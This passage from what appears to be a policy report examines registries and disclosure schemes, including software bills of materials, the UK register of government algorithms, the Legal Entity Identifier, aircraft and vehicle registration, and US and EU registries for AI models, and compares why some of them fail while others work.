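SAFECode's defence also has a weakness. If well-run companies could sign without changing anything, the form could improve security only at badly run ones, and they could do the same because nobody routinely checked. The legal risk of making a false statement to the government may have made some of them more careful, but a federal buyer could learn little from the form about whether a supplier's claims were true. The stronger argument for the form is that it is easier to strengthen a weak common standard later than to merge dozens of separate ones.

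Officials may also be slow to replace it. Participants at the 2025 government meeting were unsure how to encourage secure development without regulation and worried that the government could face legal action if it asked for more than the rules require. M-26-05 should help because it explicitly allows agencies to ask for attestations and SBOMs, but each agency now has to decide to ask.

Six months after the repeal, CISA and its partners published their longer list of SBOM fields. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* stresses that the list creates no new legal requirement and includes no test of whether an SBOM is accurate or complete. The US therefore now has a more detailed standard for SBOMs but no general duty to provide them. Some suppliers will still have to provide them under their contracts. Companies that want to work on the Golden Dome missile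 defence programme, for example, will need to prepare detailed bills of materials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

### Medical devices and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Two other laws make SBOMs a condition of selling a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before companies can sell them. Since March 2023, federal law has required companies to include an SBOM in their application if the device contains software and can connect to the internet. The FDA can turn away an application that lacks one. M-26-05 did not affect this rule, because the memorandum concerns what federal agencies buy, and OMB cannot repeal an act of Congress.

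The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a far wider range of products, from software to connected household devices. Manufacturers have to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. The Act came into force in December 2024. According to Trent, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, but most other duties, including technical documentation, will not begin until 11 December 2027.

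These laws should get many more companies to produce SBOMs than the US purchasing policy did. A device maker that ignores the FDA's rule risks losing the right to sell its device, whereas under the purchasing policy a supplier could do nothing if no federal agency asked it for an SBOM. Neither law guarantees that the list is right. A regulator can easily see that an application has no SBOM, but it would have to examine the software to discover that the list omits packlight.

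The EU rule also requires less depth than CISA recommends. An SBOM must cover at least the components that a product uses directly, which for ClinicBook are formgarden and calendrine. Its maker could leave out packlight and still comply. The documentation is mainly for regulators, and the hospital would not necessarily receive a copy.

Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's choice of tool could put it in breach of the Act without anyone noticing. For example, none of the tools they tested filled in the supplier field, although US guidance has called for it since 2021. They want the standards to define which components belong in an SBOM and to require tools to record how they found each one. This would probably help the hospital more than additional fields would, because the hospital would know what it meant when a component was missing from the list.

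### Bills of materials for AI

Several organisations now want to extend SBOMs to AI. CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary guidance on 13 May 2026 that sets out seven groups of information, according to SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials* (2026). TechInformed reports that the guidance covers AI systems, models, datasets and infrastructure. If ClinicBook added a chatbot, its list could identify the model behind the chatbot and the model's training data.

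If someone found that a popular dataset contained stolen medical records, or that attackers had tampered with a model, the hospital could search such a list for the dataset or model, much as it searched for packlight. The search would work only if the person reporting the problem used the same name as the list, and AI models and datasets are at least as hard to name consistently as software components. Developers can release a new version of a model under an old name. They also often build one model from another, so nested entries would matter here too.

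Checking the list would be harder than for ordinary software. Someone with access to a program's files can scan them for components, though imperfectly. Nobody can reliably recover a full list of training datasets from a finished model, so the hospital would have to trust the developer's list. In this respect, an AI bill of materials is closer to a self-attestation than to an inventory. Customers can use a hash to identify a model they download, but they can't check the hash of a model that runs on its developer's computers because they don't have the file.

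Many AI products are cloud services, which change often. CISA warns that producing a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service might overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests that software could fetch the current list automatically, which should reduce the work of keeping it up to date. Someone would still have to read the list, and *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* acknowledges that most customers make no meaningful use of SBOMs, even though it proposes a more elaborate bill of materials for AI.

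## The United Kingdom's register of government algorithms

The UK government runs a public online register of the algorithms that public bodies use to deal with people or to help make decisions about them. Each entry follows a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021. In February 2024 the government required central departments to fill in the register, and the register gained two entries over the next ten months. By April 2026 it had 125, even though the duty still rested on government policy, not law.

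The UK register should have been easy to fill. Its first phase covered only 17 bodies, all in central government, whereas the FCC had to reach millions of CB users and the FAA hundreds of thousands of drone owners.

### Who has to publish a record

The duty covers all government departments, as well as arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. In its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), the UK government expected this to include the Land Registry but not the National Infrastructure Commission. The government recommends the standard to councils and other public bodies but does not require it. Police forces are exempt because they are operationally independent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response*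 to an information request reported that they had submitted only two records.

A tool in live use or a pilot needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The same software may need a record for one use but not another. A program that turns handwriting into text needs one if it reads application forms for a public service, because it might misread some people's writing and harm their chances. It doesn't need one if it digitises old papers for an archive.

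The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a short explanation for the general public and a more technical one for specialists. According to a government press release from December 2024, records describe the data behind a tool, the technology it uses, how the department manages the risks and how trained staff stay in charge of decisions.

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, under which anyone can ask a public body for information it holds. A department should treat the full record as if someone had requested it, and leave out whatever it could refuse to release. In most cases this means making one answer vaguer or marking it as exempt. A department should withhold the whole record only if it could refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. According to the policy, this should be rare, but readers cannot tell whether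 a tool missing from the register is secret or a department forgot to list it.

The ATRS duty comes from government policy, not from a statute like the Freedom of Information Act. The senior civil servants who run departments approved its scope. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* describes the duty as one of the "strategic commitments" of the government's digital staff, and a body can meet this commitment by showing how it plans to publish. The scope policy sets no penalty and assigns no outside body to check that records are accurate or look for tools that have no record. A team in the Government Digital Service adds records to the register and advises departments, but each department decides which of its tools belong there. To that extent, a record resembles the self-attestations that US software suppliers used to sign.

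### A record about visitor visas

Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government* reproduces the summary of a December 2024 record for a Home Office tool called Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits), or CARS(V). The tool, which is in full use, estimates how complex a visitor visa application is likely to be, based on what applicants declare about themselves. The Home Office uses the estimate to route the application.

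Suppose the Home Office refuses someone a visitor visa and that person finds the record. They would learn that software may have influenced how officials handled the application. They could then make a freedom of information request to ask which declared attributes the tool considers and whether applications it rates as complex end in refusal more often. They could also use data protection law to request the information the Home Office holds about them. A lawyer or campaign group could ask the same questions on behalf of many applicants, perhaps to find out whether the tool treats some nationalities differently.

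The record would not show the applicant how the tool rated their application, because ATRS records describe tools, not individual cases. The scope policy also allows the Home Office to leave out details that could help people game the tool, and it may have done so. The record therefore mainly helps the applicant work out what to ask, and they would still need to use other laws to get an answer.

### Two new records in ten months

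Of the counts below, those for the pilots come from OECD OPSI, an observatory of public sector innovation. Whittaker covers 2024, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) covers January 2025. A Computer Weekly article by the campaign group Big Brother Watch gives the February figure. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and *Working in the open* cover May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, covers 2026.

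| Date | Records |
|---|---|
| Early 2023, after the pilots | 6 |
| February 2024, when the duty began | 7 |
| Early December 2024 | 9 |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 |
| 30 January 2025 | 33 |
| Late February 2025 | 47 |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 |
| End of May 2025 | Over 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The early figures may be off by one or two. The Government Digital Service says it added 53 records in the year to May 2025, which implies that there were six at the start of that period, but Whittaker's count gives at least seven at that point.

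The National Audit Office, which audits central government, surveyed 87 government bodies for its March 2024 examination of AI use. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reports that 37 percent of them had deployed AI. That is 32 bodies, presumably the same 32 that answered the survey's question about the standard. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that only eight said they always or usually complied with it. Most of them probably replied while the standard was still voluntary, so the result is better evidence of how little voluntary publication had achieved than of defiance of the new duty.

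By November 2024, the duty had been in place for nine months and had produced almost no records. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. His department said more records were due shortly, and 14 appeared in mid-December.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, discussed the matter on 30 January 2025. Luke Charters, one of its members, compared the 33 records with the hundreds of AI contracts across government. Councils had published ten of the 33 voluntarily two days earlier, so those ten did not result from the duty. Charters also asked about software that the Department for Work and Pensions uses on letters from benefit claimants, which can contain sensitive health information. Sarah Munby, the most senior official at the science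 department, replied that the tool was not yet on the register but would be.

Munby agreed that there should be more records. She said it took time to get them "up and running" and that the duty had "not been mandatory for that long". She also pointed out that publication had recently sped up. She expected about 20 more records in February, and 14 had been added by late that month.

Her explanation is partly convincing. The government did not publish its policy on which tools and organisations the duty covered until 17 December 2024, more than ten months after it announced the duty. A department could reasonably have hesitated to draft records before it knew which ones it needed. But the government was itself responsible for the delay, and it had been testing the template with public bodies since early 2022. Big Brother Watch also complained that departments had spent years experimenting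 with algorithms "behind closed doors". A department that can build or buy a tool and put it into service probably has time to describe it.

In March 2025 the committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk and that too few departments were reporting. It asked the science department to report on how well other departments were complying. In written evidence to the committee, a group of academics including Jo Bates and Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield called for mandatory registration of AI systems and for the public to have a say in what information the government releases.

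### What moved the count

The number of published records rose without any new statute or fine. Several things changed within about a year, and their effects are hard to separate. The scope policy settled what departments had to publish. The Government Digital Service had each organisation map its own tools, and in May 2025 it simplified the template, partly to reduce the number of drafts. Newspapers and MPs had begun to count the records, which made an empty register embarrassing. Publicity does not fully explain the December batch, because the science department was already preparing some records when the Guardian asked about them.

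The government also promised that by the end of 2025, departments would publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. They met that deadline, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The fixed list and deadline probably did more to get records published than declaring the standard mandatory had done in 2024, because the central team could see which records were missing and whom to chase.

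This suggests that a register can recover from a very bad start without a change in the law, at least when the body that wants it filled has some authority over those who must add the entries. The UK government can put pressure on its own departments in ways that the FAA can't with hobbyists. It has less influence over police forces, which the duty doesn't cover.

The register still has no checkpoint, but the government could use its central approval process for new digital spending as one. Munby told the committee that this process now involves closer scrutiny of high-risk uses of AI. If tools in scope could not get funding without a record or a dated plan for one, departments would have a reason to keep publishing after MPs and journalists lose interest.

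### How much the register covers

There is no reliable count of the algorithms in use, so the share covered by the 125 records is unknown. Charters's hundreds of contracts are a poor substitute for that count because many may be for things that do not need a record, such as software that summarises internal meetings. The contracts also leave out tools that departments built themselves.

The number of records is not a good measure of coverage either, because some of them were optional. The UK government's search page for the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a chatbot that helps tax officials find their own security policies, even though the scope policy excludes purely internal chatbots. The page also lists two mortgage calculators alongside tools that assess the risk of reoffending and of fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal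 Credit, the main working-age benefit. A missing record for either risk tool would matter far more than a missing record for a calculator. Records also stay on the register after a department retires the tool, so the total can grow even if the number of tools in use does not.

The departments' success in meeting their deadline covered only tools they had identified themselves, so one they overlooked would not have counted against them. It excluded tools they adopted after March 2025 and everything used by arm's-length bodies. A minister told an MP that November that arm's-length bodies had been under the duty since February 2024, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Departments probably now have records for most of the important tools they knew about in early 2025, but coverage elsewhere could be much worse.

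### Registers in other countries

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened city registers of algorithms in 2020, before the UK had published its standard, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. All three began without a law requiring officials to add entries, unlike the EU's database of high-risk AI systems.

Canada's federal register started in November 2025 with over 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). That is more than three times as many as the UK had in April 2026, over four years after it published its standard. But Canada includes systems that officials are still exploring or developing, which the UK does not require. Canada's first version also concentrated on basic details, such as each system's purpose and whether a vendor built it. Short entries are quicker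 to write, and a government that wants to know what it uses may do better to start with them and ask for more detail only about the tools that affect people most.

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey by the Global Partnership on AI, includes registers compiled by universities and civil society groups as well as by governments. An outside group can list a tool that a department would prefer not to mention, but the group has to find out about the tool first.

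### Who reads the records

Members of the public consulted by the UK government about algorithmic transparency liked the idea of published records but might not look for them, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency. They wanted specialists to be able to examine the records for them. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, which campaigns on the use of data, similarly argued that civil society organisations can read the records and explain them to everyone else.

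This is a reasonable defence of a register that few ordinary people visit. Most drivers never look up a number plate, but they benefit because the police do. The defence depends on specialists reading the records, and there is some evidence that they do. Whittaker, who writes for a law firm, went through the December 2024 batch entry by entry. Charters had looked at the register before questioning Munby, and Big Brother Watch was following it closely enough to have an up-to-date count.

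However, Charters and Big Brother Watch used the register mainly to show how much was missing from it. That put useful pressure on departments, but the register is meant more for people to read a record, find a problem with a tool and get someone to fix it. In May 2025, three and a half years after the standard first appeared, the Government Digital Service still listed checking whether the records achieve their purpose as a task for the year ahead. It could start by publishing how often people open each record and asking departments how many freedom of information requests or complaints mention one.

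## Why these registries failed and others work

The five registries did not all fail at the same part. The table compares them on the six parts of a registry, and its last row lists the part that failed first in each.

| Part | CB radio licence | Hobby drone register | EU robot register | Software attestations and SBOMs | UK algorithm register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Every user | Every owner | Never settled | Federal suppliers, for attestations only | Departments and many arm's-length bodies |
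| What an entry covers | A person or organisation | A person and all their drones | "Smart robots", defined very broadly | A supplier's practices, or a product's components | A tool, under a scope unpublished for ten months |
| Binding | A call sign the user had to say | A number on the drone, later a broadcast | Never settled | Component names that differ between tools | A name and description |
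| Relying parties | A few FCC engineers | Police, often unable to read the broadcast | Accident victims and courts | Few customers | Mainly campaigners, MPs and journalists |
| Checkpoint | None at sale | None at sale or takeoff | Possibly insurers | Federal purchasing, for attestations only | None |
| Upkeep | Five-year licence, some addresses out of date | Three-year registration | Never settled | A new list for each version | Left to each department |
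| Broke first | Checkpoint | Duty to register | Definition of the object | Relying parties | Definition of the object |

The last row involves some judgement. People could buy a CB radio without a licence, so many users were missing from the register whether or not they gave a call sign. The spoken call sign was also a weak binding, but it was probably not the main reason the licence failed. The software column combines attestations, which had a checkpoint until the White House dropped the requirement, with SBOMs, which had few readers throughout.

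### One-off and recurring causes

Some of these causes were particular to one case. A statute barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft, and a new US administration dropped its predecessor's attestation policy for software suppliers. We can learn little about registries in general from either event, but both schemes had other problems. Congress restored the drone rule within seven months, yet many police forces still could not use Remote ID years later. If the attestation policy had survived, few people would have been checking whether the suppliers' signed statements were true.

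Six causes recur, or at least could easily do so:

- Nobody refused sale or service to the unregistered (CB radio, drones, UK algorithms).
- Few people read the identifiers or lists (CB radio, drones, SBOMs).
- The scope was unclear (robots, UK algorithms, and which components belong in an SBOM).
- The identifier was hard to connect to the thing it named (CB radio, drones before Remote ID, SBOMs).
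- Entries went out of date (CB radio, and probably drones).
- There were far more registrants than staff to police them (CB radio, and probably drones).

The UK algorithm register is a counterexample to the last of these, since it had few registrants and still stayed almost empty at first.

### The registrant's decision

Someone deciding purely on cost and benefit will register if

c < b + pF

where c is the cost of registering, b is the benefit, p is the chance of being caught unregistered and F is the penalty. The cost is more than the fee. It includes time, lost privacy and any extra exposure to punishment. The FCC could fine licensed CB users but not unlicensed ones, so a licence had a cost even after it became free.

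If a hobby drone owner in 2016 valued the few minutes of form-filling at $5, the $5 fee brought the cost of registering for three years, c, to $10. If the benefit, b, was zero and the owner expected the maximum civil penalty of $27,500, registering was worthwhile when the chance of being caught in those three years was above about 1 in 2,750. But the FAA had said it would rely mainly on education. If the owner expected a $100 fine instead, the chance had to be above 10 percent, which seems far higher than the actual chance under a rule that nobody enforced at sale or takeoff.

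Even so, hobbyists held more than 760,000 registrations by May 2017. Most of them probably registered simply to follow the law, without calculating odds, and b can include that motive. The formula also applies only to people who know they have to register.

Suppose instead that signing the federal attestation costs a software supplier $20,000 in staff and legal time, and that federal sales bring it $200,000 in profit. If agencies won't buy without the form, b is $200,000 and the supplier will sign even if p is zero. A checkpoint like this makes registration worth having, so the government doesn't need to search for those who lack it. For an SBOM that no customer requests, b is close to zero and there is no penalty, so a supplier has little reason to produce one.

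The checkpoint also makes lying more attractive. Suppose the company would have to spend $500,000 to start following the required practices. It would lose money by complying honestly, and would do better to give up its federal sales. But signing falsely would bring in $180,000 after the cost of the paperwork, so a dishonest company would sign unless it expected to lose more than that from being caught.

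### Coverage and false registrations

Hadfield and her co-authors argued that registering AI models would let the police concentrate on those who evade registration. Whether this works depends heavily on coverage. In a hypothetical example, a website receives visits from 1,000 agents, of which 10 are malicious and never register.

| Share of the 990 honest agents that register | Honest agents unregistered | Malicious agents unregistered | Malicious share of unregistered agents |
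|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 396 | 10 | About 2.5% |
| 90% | 99 | 10 | About 9% |
| 99% | About 10 | 10 | About half |

At 60 percent coverage, being unregistered is only weak evidence of malice. Suppose 990 honest agents and 10 malicious ones visit a website, and none of the malicious ones are registered. If 60 percent of the honest agents are registered, blocking every unregistered agent would turn away 396 honest agents along with the 10 malicious ones. At 99 percent, it would turn away only about 10 honest agents. Nearly all of the improvement comes as coverage approaches 100 percent, so a registry that reaches 90 percent may still do little to help websites identify malicious agents. It could still help to trace the agents that did register.

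False and stolen registrations undo much of this. Suppose that 99 percent of honest agents are registered, but 8 of the 10 malicious agents have false or stolen registrations. About 12 agents are then unregistered, and only 2 of them (about 17 percent) are malicious. The other 8 malicious agents are among roughly 988 registered ones, and a website that trusts registration will let them in. If they stole their registrations, the evidence will also point to innocent people.

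False registrations are also likely to increase as coverage grows. When many honest agents are unregistered, a malicious agent can stay unregistered without attracting much attention. Once nearly every honest agent is registered, an unregistered one stands out, so a false registration becomes worth obtaining.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

The five cases were chosen because they failed, so they can't show whether successful registries have the same faults. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a useful test of this. It is a 20-character code for companies, funds and other legal entities that take part in financial transactions, and its backers now want to use it for AI agents too. The G20 governments endorsed it in 2012, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to identify the parties to cross-border trades.

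According to the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), entities supply their own details and an accredited issuer checks them against sources such as company registers. Entities are supposed to confirm the details each year. In almost all countries, an entity could get an identifier for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less. The Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF) publishes all the records for anyone to use for free.

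In January 2018, new EU rules prohibited investment firms from acting for a client that needed an LEI and did not have one, a restriction known as "no LEI, no trade". Issuers gave out an average of 5,600 codes a month in 2016 and more than 100,000 a month in the three months before the rule took effect, according to a speech by Verena Ross of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator (Markets Media, *ESMA’s Verena Ross*, 2018). The total number of codes doubled from 550,000 in August 2017 to 1,097,000 in February 2018.

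The rule took time to work. In December 2017, ESMA heard that some firms would not get LEIs from all their clients in time, perhaps partly because the rule covered clients in countries with no such requirement. Regulators allowed a six-month transition, which ended on 2 July 2018, according to ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018). Markets Media's *ESMA Chair* (2018) reports that by June 2018, 95.5 percent of the financial instruments in ESMA's reference data had the correct LEI.

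The Financial Stability Board found that LEIs identified the reporting parties for close to 100 percent of the value of privately negotiated derivatives in most of its member jurisdictions. But only 2 to 7 percent of all eligible legal entities in Canada, the EU and the US had an LEI, and the share was much lower elsewhere. Companies that never trade securities have no use for one. Adoption was generally much lower where regulators only encouraged companies to get an LEI, and the Board thought overall coverage was too low for voluntary demand to drive adoption.

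The LEI has been less successful at keeping entries current. In July 2026, 1,187,480 of its 3,390,204 records (35 percent) had lapsed, according to GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026). A lapsed code still identifies a particular entity, and its details may well be right, but nobody has confirmed them in the past year. If the company has changed its name, it might get a second code by mistake.

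The rules at the checkpoint explain some of this. EU derivatives traders had to keep their own LEIs current, and fewer than 1 percent of the codes in their reports had lapsed. But ESMA's *LEI of the issuer* (2016) said trading venues were not expected to ensure that companies issuing securities had renewed their codes. ESMA later proposed to check renewal in derivatives reports only for the reporting party and whoever was responsible for the report. A company gains very little by paying to renew its LEI if it knows that nobody checks the expiry date.

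Neither fees nor a formal duty to renew fully explains the differences between countries. In early 2019, Japan had a renewal rate of 92 percent without an explicit duty to renew, while the US had 46 percent and the UK 52 percent despite duties covering some uses. China charged its own companies nothing, but only 57 percent renewed. In the second quarter of 2026, China had a non-renewal rate of 97.8 percent, while Japan's renewal rate was still 89.8 percent, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026).

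### Aircraft and cars

Crewed aircraft have a stricter checkpoint than drones, because an owner needs a registration to get an airworthiness certificate and needs both to fly legally. Even so, about a third of the FAA's 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate, according to its *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010). Owners were supposed to report sales, deaths, scrapped aircraft and new addresses, but many didn't. Registrations never expired, so the errors accumulated.

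Some aviation businesses wanted the FAA to enforce the existing reporting duty with fines or cancellations. The FAA replied that it already had those powers. But many of its revocation orders came back as undeliverable, and it could not safely reuse an aircraft's number because a new owner might still be flying under it. Since threats were of little use against owners it could not find, the FAA instead made every registration expire unless the owner renewed it.

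The FAA estimated how different renewal periods would affect accuracy and cost.

| Option | Records expected to be inaccurate | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system, with no expiry | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

The FAA chose a registration period of three years. Congress later told it to allow seven years for noncommercial aircraft. The FAA could not tell these apart from commercial aircraft in its register, so its *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) extended the period to seven years for all aircraft. If the 2010 estimates are still roughly right, more than a fifth of the records could eventually be wrong. The FAA can now demand a new form early, but only when it learns of a mistake.

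Renewal also doesn't help if the owner's original answers were misleading. GAO's *Aviation* (2020) found that the FAA generally accepted applicants' own statements without verifying their identity or ownership. A shell company, a trust or a paid nominee can appear as the owner while someone else controls the aircraft. In April 2024, 12 of GAO's 15 recommendations to the FAA remained open, according to GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024).

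UK cars offer a better measure of coverage, although the data cover vehicle tax rather than registration. In 2023, the government used cameras at 269 roadside sites to read more than a million number plates. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) estimated that 1.3 percent of vehicles in traffic were untaxed. Of the untaxed vehicles it could match to a past record, more than half had been untaxed for under two months. About 22 percent were officially between keepers, compared with 1 percent of taxed vehicles. Many of these cases probably reflected late paperwork after a sale rather than determined evasion. Since 2014, a car's tax has ended automatically when it changes hands, so the new keeper has to deal with the authorities immediately.

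The survey cannot detect a cloned plate, which copies the number of another vehicle that may be taxed. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Ghosts on the road* summarises a report in which a cross-party group of MPs says that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may have plates that break the rules, including some designed to defeat cameras. Some of those plates may still be readable. Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* adds that 34,455 registered suppliers can make plates, with no background checks, and that victims of cloning have faced fines and police investigations for other people's offences.

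Drivers have a motive to cheat because cameras now use the plate to collect money. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifth Report* (2007–08 session) explained that people used false or cloned plates to avoid congestion charges. As in the agent example, a false identifier becomes more valuable when the identifier is used for more purposes.

### Which causes survive the comparison

The lack of a checkpoint is the best-supported explanation for low coverage. LEI registrations rose sharply just before the deadline after which firms had to refuse clients without an LEI, and it is hard to think of another reason for so large a rise. But a registry can grow without a checkpoint, as the UK algorithm register did after the government put pressure on its own departments.

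A lack of readers also remains a plausible explanation for why some registries failed. Banks routinely check LEIs and cameras check number plates, whereas a customer can file an SBOM without opening it. What readers check matters too, since a bank that checks only whether an LEI exists will not keep the LEI's details current.

The ratio of registrants to staff does not by itself explain why registries fail. The UK vehicle register and the LEI both work, though the UK has around 40 million vehicles and the LEI has over three million active records, many more than most failed registries ever had. The FCC struggled because its own engineers had to find offenders one at a time. Cameras, or companies that want to make a sale, can check far more people than a small inspectorate.

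Stale entries and weak bindings are also found in registries that work. A third of aircraft records were wrong, a third of LEIs have lapsed, and thieves copy number plates, yet people still use all three systems. These faults limit what a registry can be used for. An old address may not matter to a bank that only wants to tell two companies apart, but it matters a great deal to an investigator looking for an owner.

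Unclear scope is harder to judge as a cause of failure. It badly damaged the robot and algorithm registers, while the working registries list cars, aircraft and legal entities, which are relatively easy to count. But registries may work because their objects are stable, in which case careful drafting would not have rescued a register of robots. Companies also had official records before the LEI existed. In the second quarter of 2026, issuers could fully confirm the basic details of 87.9 percent of LEIs from public sources. A new registry of software would have no comparable records to check against.

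It is also unclear whether the benefits of registration justify its cost. The Financial Stability Board heard complaints that regulators and large financial institutions gain most from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), while many smaller companies pay for it and see little benefit. Several authorities reported better data, but only the EU members and the US, which had the most uses for the LEI, reported that it had cut costs.

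"No LEI, no trade" may also have succeeded because the EU could impose it on every EU investment firm at once. A firm that refused a client without an LEI had little reason to fear that a local competitor would accept them. If a single website requires agent IDs, its customers may take their agents to a rival that doesn't require them.

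## AI model registries in the United States, Europe and China

The US federal government, the EU, China and New York State have each created or attempted a registry for AI, but none lists individual agents. The federal scheme covered the largest models and ended after less than fifteen months. The EU is preparing a database of AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. China lists algorithms and chatbots that serve the public, and New York has just begun to register large developers.

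### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will be that capable, so the order based the reporting threshold on the amount of computing instead. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

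The order also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations that set the main threshold for models. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks. Reports on clusters therefore gave officials a second way to find large models. If a company had a big enough cluster but reported no training, officials could ask how it was using the cluster. The FCC and FAA had no comparable way to find unlicensed radio users or unregistered drone owners.

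The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used this power for one-off surveys, including one on AI in 1994. It sent a compulsory survey to AI companies in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule for regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

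Under the proposed rule, a company would have emailed the Bureau each quarter if it planned a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the company's safety tests, and who held the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

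The Act makes the answers confidential, so only the government would have read them. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Companies that refused could have faced civil or criminal penalties (Bullock, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, 2024). The maximum criminal fine under section 705 is only $10,000, but a court can also impose up to a year in prison.

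Several prominent Republicans called the use of the Defense Production Act unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency law in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to making defence equipment. Bullock thought this was a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal argument, given how broadly Congress had written the Act. Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company that had to report, and none of those that commented objected to the basic idea. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted standardised questions.

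Bullock predicted that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never issued a final rule. The duty was vulnerable because it depended on an order that a new president could cancel, much as the White House later dropped the attestation policy for software suppliers. The threshold and the small number of companies played no part in its end. Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to restore the duty.

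The government did not publish the survey answers, so it is hard to judge how useful the reports would have been. Bullock's main argument for the rule was that officials would learn which safety information to ask for by collecting it, but they had little chance to learn this from one survey.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and migration. For example, a company that makes a program for ranking job applicants must register itself and the program in an EU database before selling the program in the EU. A city council that uses the program to hire staff must register that use as well, but a private employer does not have to.

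Now suppose another company's program only converts CVs into a common format. The company may conclude that the program is not high-risk, even though recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and so avoid most of the Act's requirements. No regulator has to approve this decision in advance, but the company must still register the program, which gives regulators a list of claimed exemptions to check. Without that list, regulators could not tell whether a missing program was exempt or had been forgotten, which is the problem readers of the UK algorithm register have.

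The European Commission tried to remove this duty in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both put it back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of their deal. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that they reduced the information companies must enter. This was a sensible compromise, because a regulator can see from a short entry that a company has claimed an exemption, and the company must keep a record of its reasons anyway.

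The amendments had a much larger effect on dates. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, but only the listed uses must be registered in the EU database. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

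The database will therefore probably contain little before December 2027, and it may fill slowly even then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for systems already on the market, which have to comply only once their makers significantly change the design. A company that wants to avoid registering has an incentive to launch early and then make no significant design changes.

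The public will be able to read most of the EU database, but not the entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that these go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The UK published a record of the tool that sorts its visitor visa applications, but an EU country's equivalent would probably be in the secure section. Applicants could not read that entry, even though these systems are among those that can affect people most.

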